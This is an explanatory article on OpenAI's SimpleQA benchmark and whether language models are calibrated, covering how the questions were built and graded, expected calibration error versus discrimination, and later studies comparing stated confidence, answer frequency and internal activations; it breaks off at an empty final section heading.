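# SimpleQA's calibration findings: whether language models know what they know

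## What SimpleQA is and what calibration means

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions for large language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released it on 30 October 2024 with a blog post, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). In a paper that November, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain how they built the test and report eight models' scores. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, and a model has to give it without searching the web.

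Researchers can use SimpleQA to count hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact, and to test whether models "know what they know". A model that does is well calibrated, meaning its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Short questions suit this purpose because measuring calibration requires marking each answer right or wrong, which is seldom possible for a long reply with dozens of claims.

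### How OpenAI built and graded the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions, each with an answer and a link to a supporting page. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" would fail because both Chicago and a law firm are good answers, so the trainer had to ask for the city or the company. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

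The questions also had to be hard. While writing each one, the trainer graded four answers from OpenAI models, and had to write a different question if none was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to include some easier questions and make it possible to distinguish between small models. SimpleQA therefore consists of questions that OpenAI's own models tended to get wrong, which matters when interpreting any confidence figure measured on it.

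A ChatGPT model with a long list of instructions does the grading. It compares each response with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the response contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the response does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either. "I don't know" is the plainest case.

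SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong answer incorrect even if the response hedges. One sample question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk scored too is incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

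The SimpleQA paper discusses the calibration of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6%. OpenAI designed the other two models to spend more time reasoning before they answer. Of these, o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly and the smaller o1-mini 8.1%. The best Anthropic model tested answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions do not seem to be hard only for OpenAI's models.

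The SimpleQA paper's calibration findings for "o1" apply only to o1-preview and o1-mini, because the full o1 model was not in the study. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's safety report on the full model, was published on 5 December. It reports accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA, but not calibration.

### Errors in the data

If a reference answer is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, and the model looks more overconfident than it is. To check for this, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. OpenAI found that 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's, such as giving only a year when the question asked for the month too. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance between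 two cities. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research reviewed the whole set and, in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000, though most of the questions they removed were not wrong. They dropped 1,231 questions that shared a source page with another question and 431 near-duplicates; the original set has 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed another 809 because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and 637 more to balance the topics and types of answer. Dates made up 32.8% of the answers in the original set. They make up 22% in the new one, according to Epoch AI's page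 about the benchmark, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*.

Haas and colleagues then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions. They removed 145, about 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources could not be reconciled, and corrected some of the other reference answers. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the two figures are not quite comparable. In the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a faulty reference answer is one reason all three might fail. So 12% probably overstates the problem in the original set. The 3% covers only faults that led one extra trainer to a different answer, so it may well be too low.

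They also changed the grading. The original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The new reference answers include an acceptable range, so 8,333 is marked correct where the source gives 8,282. Removing the disputed questions and adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. The score combines two accuracy measures, but it is close to plain accuracy for a model that attempts nearly every question, as this one does. An error of about four points could explain slight overconfidence on SimpleQA, but not large overconfidence.

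The last step made the set harder again by removing 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, and average scores on the two versions were almost the same. Models have improved a lot since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on the verified set for Gemini 3 Pro. The 2024 calibration results, however, are based on the original questions and grading.

### Calibration and how to measure it

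A model is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy at every level of confidence. Of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, 75% are right; of those it gives with 20% confidence, 20% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

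Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single right or wrong answer cannot show that 75% was the proper confidence to have in it. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its overall accuracy. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of SimpleQA right, so it would have to average about 9% confidence to be calibrated there.

No test has enough answers at exactly 73% confidence to check the condition point by point. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives the calibration curve, which many papers call a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The model is overconfident where the curve falls below the diagonal, because its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident where the curve rises above it. Guo and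 colleagues point out that the curve doesn't show how many answers are behind each point. A large dip may come from only a handful of answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts those numbers back in. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

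Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of groups, and |B<sub>m</sub>| the number of answers in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 | 2 |

The ECE is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 percentage points, or 0.15. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, but the ECE doesn't distinguish the two because it adds the absolute size of each gap. The direction of the error is visible only on the curve. Comparing mean confidence (67%) with overall accuracy (56%) gives a difference of only 11 points, because the underconfidence in the third group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two.

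The ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Some use groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and others put an equal number of answers in each group, so ECEs from different papers are not always comparable.

### Calibration is not discrimination

If a model is right 38% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and gives 38% as its confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to trust, because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which particular answers are wrong.

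The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 38% scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A model scores 1 if all its right answers have higher confidence than all its wrong ones. The model in the table scores about 0.67.

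If we relabel that model's confidence levels so that 90% becomes 70%, 60% becomes 50% and 20% becomes 30%, the ECE falls from 0.15 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the answers are still in the same order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the opposite example, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount, which worsens its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Poor calibration is thus sometimes easy to fix, given enough graded answers to work out the relabelling, but poor discrimination is harder to fix because no relabelling that keeps the order will improve it. In published work on factual questions, the AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85, according to the review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

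### What earlier studies had found

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question before OpenAI did, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one experiment they showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". Calibration improved with size, and the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Its calibration was poor without worked examples in the prompt and improved when the researchers added some.

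Wei and colleagues cite this work as support for their finding that larger models are better calibrated. The support is less direct than it may sound, because Kadavath and colleagues took probabilities from inside the model instead of asking it to write a percentage. They also worked almost entirely with models that had only been through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

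OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained GPT-4 was well calibrated and that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made its calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a brief experiment with models trained on human feedback. They could largely correct it by flattening the models' probabilities with one fixed adjustment, which suggests that the training had inflated the models' confidence more than it had weakened their ability to tell likely answers from unlikely ones.

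The finding has held up in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six recent open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the ECE by 13.1 points. The effect of size is less settled. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by how often a model repeats an answer. Their tests included SimpleQA, and they found that pre-trained models were well calibrated whether large or small.

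All four OpenAI models in the SimpleQA calibration study had gone through post-training, so earlier evidence suggested they would be overconfident.

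## Asking a model how confident it is

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it. With each SimpleQA question, Wei and colleagues asked the model for its "best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%". The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with one field for the answer and one for the score. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives an example from a longer prompt. On the Frank Rosenblatt Award question, a leading model answered Geoffrey Hinton instead of Michio Sugeno, with 93% confidence.

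The model writes its confidence score as text, just as it writes its answer, so the score is not a direct measurement of the model's internal state. The answer field comes first, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has already written its answer when it gives the score.

Wei and colleagues sorted the graded answers by stated confidence into 15 groups of equal width and plotted each group's accuracy. For all four OpenAI models, accuracy rose with stated confidence, which they call a reassuring sign that models have some notion of confidence. But all four curves were well below the diagonal, so every model overstated its confidence. The curve for o1-preview was closer to the diagonal than the one for o1-mini, and GPT-4o's was closer than GPT-4o-mini's. Wei and colleagues published the curves without a table or an ECE, so there is no exact figure for the size of the overconfidence.

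The groups are probably coarser than they look, because models tend to give round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for confidence scores on a test about life expectancy, and every score from GPT-4o was a multiple of 5%. If GPT-4o did the same on SimpleQA, each group contains only one or two different scores.

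Wei and colleagues also don't explain how they treated questions that a model declined to answer. In their main accuracy test, o1-mini left 28.5% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1%. Asking for a best guess probably reduces these numbers, but may not bring them to zero. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reused the SimpleQA prompt in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and found that when models declined, they nearly always gave a confidence close to zero. A response with 0% confidence and no correct answer counts as perfectly calibrated, so including such responses would lower the ECE of a model that often declines.

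### Later tests of the same kind

He, Li and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Chinese SimpleQA*, for which they wrote 3,000 new questions in Chinese and asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The two pairs of OpenAI models ranked in the same order as before. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, calibration improved with each increase in size. Every model was overconfident wherever its stated confidence was above 50%.

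In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used real conversations between users and ChatGPT to build SimpleDevQA, a set of 5,529 questions about software development. Accuracy again rose with stated confidence, but all the models were again much less accurate than their stated confidence implied. Models find these questions easier than SimpleQA's, with GPT-4o answering about 62% of the harder half correctly, so the overconfidence is not limited to obscure trivia.

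Kim and colleagues are more pessimistic. They ran the SimpleQA prompt on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of trivia questions, and found that models from several families consistently gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. They conclude that the score adds little information beyond a model's "I don't know" answers.

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) plotted how often models gave each confidence score on 938 questions about Korean culture. The models often gave a score near 100%, even for wrong answers. A calibration curve can still rise when this happens, but it doesn't show how many answers are in each group. If a model claims 90% or more for most of its answers, the lower part of its curve is based on very few.

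### Are larger models better calibrated?

Wei and colleagues present their result as consistent with earlier evidence that larger models are better calibrated. But the larger models also got far more questions right, and this alone could produce the difference. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%. If both had stated 90% confidence in every answer, GPT-4o would have been overconfident by 52 points and GPT-4o-mini by 81. GPT-4o would look much better calibrated, although neither model's stated confidence would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

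Something close to this seems to happen. Chhikara reports the ECEs of nine models on SimpleQA, and Ko and colleagues report ECEs for the models they tested. The last column of this table adds each model's accuracy to its ECE. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is its average confidence. The sum is too high if the model is underconfident in some groups.

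| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Implied average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 75.0 | 83 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4 | 61.2 | 82 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35.1 | 45.0 | 80 |
| KoSimpleQA | Gemma 3 4B | 6.6 | 92.2 | 99 |
| KoSimpleQA | Gemma 3 12B | 17.2 | 80.8 | 98 |
| KoSimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 28.3 | 70.0 | 98 |

The ECE falls by 30 points across the GPT-4 models and by 22 across the three sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Average confidence hardly changes in either family, so the larger models have lower ECEs almost entirely because they answer more questions correctly.

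The two tests should not be compared because their prompts differ. Chhikara's prompt includes six worked examples with scores between 25 and 91, which may have kept the models from giving higher scores, while Ko and colleagues used a short prompt much like OpenAI's.

Chhikara interprets the results inconsistently, writing in one passage that overconfidence on SimpleQA persists across model sizes and in another that larger scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty. The sums in the table support only the first claim. The Qwen2.5 results don't settle the question, because the four models rank in the same order on accuracy as on calibration, with accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA rising from 16.2% for the smallest to 48.4% for the largest.

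The same thing happens within a single model when Chhikara breaks down the SimpleQA results by type of answer. GPT-4o was right on 43.6% of the questions about places, with an ECE of 0.35, and on 28.7% of those about people, with an ECE of 0.51. Both pairs of figures imply an average confidence of about 79%, so GPT-4o was about as confident on people as on places despite being much less accurate.

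The larger models are still better calibrated in one sense, because an answer that GPT-4o scores at 80% is wrong less often than one that GPT-4o-mini scores at 80%. A less accurate model should give lower scores, and it is a real fault if it doesn't. But the results do not show that larger models are better at recognising what they don't know. Sometimes the more accurate model has the higher ECE. Meta's Llama 3 70B answered 12.7% of SimpleQA correctly in Chhikara's test, with an ECE of 0.76. Meta's later Llama 4 Scout answered only 6.7% correctly but had an ECE of 0.63, because its average stated confidence was about 70%, compared with nearly 90% for the older model.

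### How choosing hard questions affects the result

OpenAI kept only questions that its own models had got wrong, which can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The size of this effect depends on how consistently the model answers.

A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 75% confidence gets 750 of them right. A filter then removes those 750 questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, it will get all 250 remaining questions wrong while still being 75% confident in its answers. If instead every attempt at every question has a 75% chance of success, the model will get 75% of the remaining questions right on a fresh attempt, so it will still appear perfectly calibrated.

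Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose the chance of a right answer varies from question to question, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². A question with chance *q* fails on one attempt, and so survives the filter, with probability 1 − *q*. The accuracy of a fresh attempt at the surviving questions is therefore

$$\frac{E[q(1-q)]}{E[1-q]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

If the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 55% chance on the other half, the mean is 75% and the variance is 0.04. Accuracy after filtering is 0.75 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.59, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident by 16 points.

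OpenAI's actual rule is somewhat less strict, since one wrong answer in four was enough to keep a question. The effect should be strongest for models that make the same mistakes as GPT-4, which supplied most of those answers. Nobody has measured how much of the gap in the SimpleQA curves comes from this filter. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because models are also very overconfident on hard questions that weren't selected for wrong answers.

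### Overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance, and tested 11 models on six sets of questions, which did not include SimpleQA. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied greatly with difficulty. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, with a stated confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it was right 93% of the time, but its stated confidence was 79%, lower than on the logic puzzles.

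Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to isolate it. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. The researchers can make the task harder or easier without changing the kind of question or selecting questions based on models' errors.

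With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 points as the task got easier, while the real probability rose by 82. Whenever confidence changes less than accuracy, a hard enough test will produce overconfidence and an easy enough one underconfidence. Every model overstated its confidence on SimpleQA, but SimpleQA is hard by design, so this result is weak evidence of how the same models behave on easier questions.

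Chhikara's results follow the same pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy was 35% on SimpleQA, 56% on FaVIQ, a moderately difficult dataset, and 90% on TriviaQA. Its ECE on the three was 0.45, 0.32 and 0.07. Chhikara also turned the questions into multiple choice by listing the right answer with three wrong ones. On SimpleQA this raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73% and cut its ECE to 0.04, which Chhikara presents as a way to reduce overconfidence. Yet these figures imply an average confidence of at most 77%, compared with about 80% without the options. GPT-4o's confidence barely changed, and its ECE fell mainly because the options made the questions easier.

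On TriviaQA the options had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 95.6%, but its ECE also rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence. But GPT-4o was wrong on only 4.4% of its answers, so even if its stated confidence were always 100%, overconfidence could account for only 4.4 of the 8.3 points of calibration error. At least 3.9 points must be underconfidence, as the hard-easy effect would predict on such an easy test.

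The newer Gemini 3 Pro scores 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. If its stated confidence averaged 80%, as GPT-4o's did in Chhikara's test, it would be overconfident by only about 8 points. It would look far better calibrated than GPT-4o even if it were no better at judging its own answers.

### Comparing models of similar accuracy

A fairer comparison uses models that are about equally accurate. LifeEval makes this possible because nobody can predict exactly when a person will die, so even the best possible answers would score 56.8%. Nearly all the models scored between 53% and 55%.

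Model size made no clear difference to calibration. Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.185, worse than the 0.142 of Llama 3.1 8B, even though the larger model was slightly more accurate. Reasoning seems to matter more. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

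Memory may explain some of this. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs that the answers relied on remembered life tables. They found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These two Claude models still had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model. The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself is the cause.

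Ko and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, because they ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. For Qwen 3, reasoning lowered the ECE at all six sizes, by between 4 and 13 points. The 8-billion-parameter version's ECE fell from 89.9 to 76.6 points, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 5.3% to 8.1%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from lower stated confidence, though the model was still very overconfident. But reasoning raised the ECE of LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B from 68.4 to 77.4 points.

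### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A model's confidence can also be measured without asking the model to state it. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the model's confidence in answer C.

Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The two measures had similar expected calibration errors, and stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in most cases. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and fewer than 1% were multiples of 5%.

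Michael and colleagues point out a serious weakness in their comparison, which is that the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. So the token probability mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat what it has just written. Token probabilities are also harder to use with SimpleQA because it has no answer options. The same answer can take several forms, such as a full name or a surname, and the probability of any one form understates the model's confidence in the answer.

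## Asking the same question many times

The second way to measure a model's confidence is by how often it repeats an answer, without asking it how confident it is. Wei and colleagues asked each model every SimpleQA question 100 times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. If a model names Michio Sugeno in 90 of 100 attempts, its answer frequency on that question is 90%. A model is calibrated on this measure if its answer frequencies match its accuracy.

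### How the measurement works

A model's answers vary because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token *i* a score of *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. At temperature 1, which Wei and colleagues used, it samples from its unadjusted probabilities, so an answer's frequency estimates the probability the model gives it. A different temperature would change these frequencies. For example, a token with a 60% chance against a single rival at temperature 1 has a 69% chance at temperature 0.5.

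The prompt was the same as for stated confidence, but this measurement ignores the score that the model writes. Wei and colleagues grouped the 100 answers to each question by exact string match, so only answers that were identical character for character counted as the same. They kept only the most frequent answer to each question. They then sorted the questions by the frequency of that answer into 30 equal groups of about 144 questions and compared each group's frequency with its accuracy. Equal groups ensure that no point represents only a handful of answers. Even so, if a group's true accuracy is 50%, chance alone can easily move the measured figure by 8 percentage points in either direction.

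Accuracy rose with answer frequency for all four models. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. o1-preview was the best calibrated of the four, with answer frequencies roughly equal to its accuracy. The finding that every model was overconfident therefore concerns stated confidence.

Wei and colleagues note that a 2023 paper by Xuezhi Wang and others, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar link between frequency and accuracy for a different model on math word problems. Self-consistency improves answers by having the model work through a problem several times and choosing the most common answer (*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, 2026). The SimpleQA study uses the share of attempts that give that answer as a measure of confidence.

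### Different wordings of the same answer

String matching undercounts an answer when the model words it in different ways. Suppose 100 attempts at a question about a date produce "12 March 1985" 40 times, "March 12, 1985" 22 times, "5 May 1985" 30 times and various other dates 8 times. String matching treats the first two as different answers and gives the most common answer a frequency of 40%, while grouping by meaning gives it 62%.

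String matching can make a model look less overconfident than it is. If all of a model's answers were split like this one and 40% of them were right, string matching would show perfect calibration, while grouping by meaning would show that the model was overconfident by 22 points. String matching never overestimates the frequency of the most common answer, because merging different wordings can make the largest group bigger but never smaller.

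String matching can also misidentify the most frequent answer. If the 62 answers in the example had come in three formats, with 24, 20 and 18 answers each, "5 May 1985" would have had the highest count, at 30.

The problem could affect much of SimpleQA. About a third of its answers are dates, 24.1% are people (whose names can appear with or without a middle name), and 15.3% are numbers. Some of o1-preview's apparent calibration may therefore come from string matching. The effect would be small if o1-preview nearly always writes a given date or name the same way, but Wei and colleagues report no results grouped by meaning, so we can't tell from the published curves.

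### Grouping answers by meaning

One remedy is to have another model group the answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) counts two answers as the same if a language model judges that each implies the other. This test puts "12 March 1985" and "1985" in separate groups, because the full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SimpleQA. They collected 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models and used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning. They call the calibration error computed from these groups Sem-ECE.

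Wang and colleagues dealt with a second bias, which makes frequencies too high. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, each has a true probability of 50%. But in any set of attempts, one answer will usually appear more often by chance, and its frequency is the one reported. The more common answer's share averages 62% with 10 attempts and 54% with 100. They therefore also calculated a held-out frequency. They split the 50 answers in half, chose the most common answer in one half and measured its frequency in the other, then averaged over ten random splits.

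The table shows their results on SimpleQA. The last three columns are ECEs in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence | Frequency | Frequency, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 51.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9 | 37.7 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9 | 60.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 51.2 |

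Answer frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence for four of the five models. The comparison may slightly favor frequency, because Wang and colleagues recorded a stated confidence of 100% whenever they couldn't find a score in a response. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated confidence was closer to its accuracy of 48.2% than its answer frequency, which averaged 83.5%.

None of the five models was close to calibrated on answer frequency, and all were probably overconfident. The held-out version gives lower frequencies and a smaller error for every model, whereas lowering the confidence of a model that was underconfident overall would normally increase its error. These results can't show how o1-preview would have done under the same method, because it wasn't tested. But they do show that we shouldn't expect every capable model to be well calibrated on answer frequency.

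### How many attempts are enough

Asking 4,326 questions 100 times each takes 432,600 responses per model. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer attempts would be enough, using eight models that answer questions about medical images. They collected 100 answers per question from the smaller models and 20 from the larger ones, then simulated the results with fewer answers. They concluded that 10 to 20 attempts per question are enough for a stable estimate of calibration and that going up to 100 adds little.

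Their simulation redraws only the frequency of the answer that was already most common. In ten real attempts, a different answer might be most common, so the simulation probably understates the error from small samples. Wang and colleagues tested smaller samples of real SimpleQA answers, from 10 to 50 per question. As the number of attempts grew, the ordinary and held-out errors converged from opposite sides. On questions where the top two answers were close, the gap between the two errors shrank roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes about four times as many attempts.

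The right number of attempts also depends on the purpose. For an answer with a true probability of 50%, the standard error of the measured frequency is 16 percentage points with 10 attempts, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but 10 attempts are too few to reliably tell whether a model's confidence in one answer is 50% or 65%. Two attempts can't measure calibration, though a disagreement between them can still be a reason to abstain.

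### Mistakes that a model repeats

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an answer frequency of 100%, and neither more attempts nor better grouping of its answers will reveal the mistake. Frequency measures how consistent a model's answers are, which is useful only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 questions from TriviaQA and compared each answer with three further attempts. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three further attempts supported the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, and this happened in two of them.

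In the same test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. Its AUROC was 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures rest on 17 errors in total, and three further attempts give only a coarse measure of agreement. Still, together with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, they are evidence against treating answer frequency as a model's "true" confidence and stated confidence as a poor approximation of it.

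*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests also looking at token probabilities, since a model might repeat a wrong answer while giving its words a low probability. This is unlikely to help much with short answers at temperature 1, because if a model writes the same few words in nearly every attempt, their probability must be high.

### Why the two measures differ

Answer frequency summarises 100 attempts, but a model that states its confidence has usually made only one, and may have no good way of telling what it would have answered on the other 99. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this explanation with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They asked it 270 questions from five datasets, including SimpleQA, and had it give an answer and a confidence score after different amounts of reasoning. To make the model reason for longer, they added the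 word "Wait" when it was about to stop.

For comparison, they also collected ten answers to each question without any reasoning and calculated their semantic entropy. This measures how widely the answers spread over groups with different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they diverge.

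On questions that only required recalling a fact, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning. With about 220 tokens of reasoning it rose to 0.84, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy. Accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53%, so the model had mainly become better at judging its answers. Podolak and Verma think that the model uses the reasoning to search for alternative answers, then bases its confidence score on what it finds. To support this, they showed the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict the final answer. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the first model's own score (0.841 against 0.851).

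Discrimination improved, but overconfidence remained. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence across all the questions still averaged about 80% for wrong answers, compared with 95% for right ones. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering made models more confident even when they chose the wrong option.

Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no internal sense of its uncertainty. Their results don't establish this, because the model could have such information and fail to use it when writing a score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this failure in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

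As a model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar looked for a direction in the space of activations that predicted how often the model would answer correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one whose predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, without asking the model about its confidence. They then looked for a direction that predicted the model's stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.04. Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly at right angles, so they repeated the test with ten directions for each signal. The two sets were almost as far apart as random sets.

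When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. Asking for an answer together with the confidence score made the alignment worse, and the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This effect may not carry over to SimpleQA, which also asks for both but puts the answer first, because Miao and Ungar's prompt asked for the confidence score first.

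### Can stated confidence be improved?

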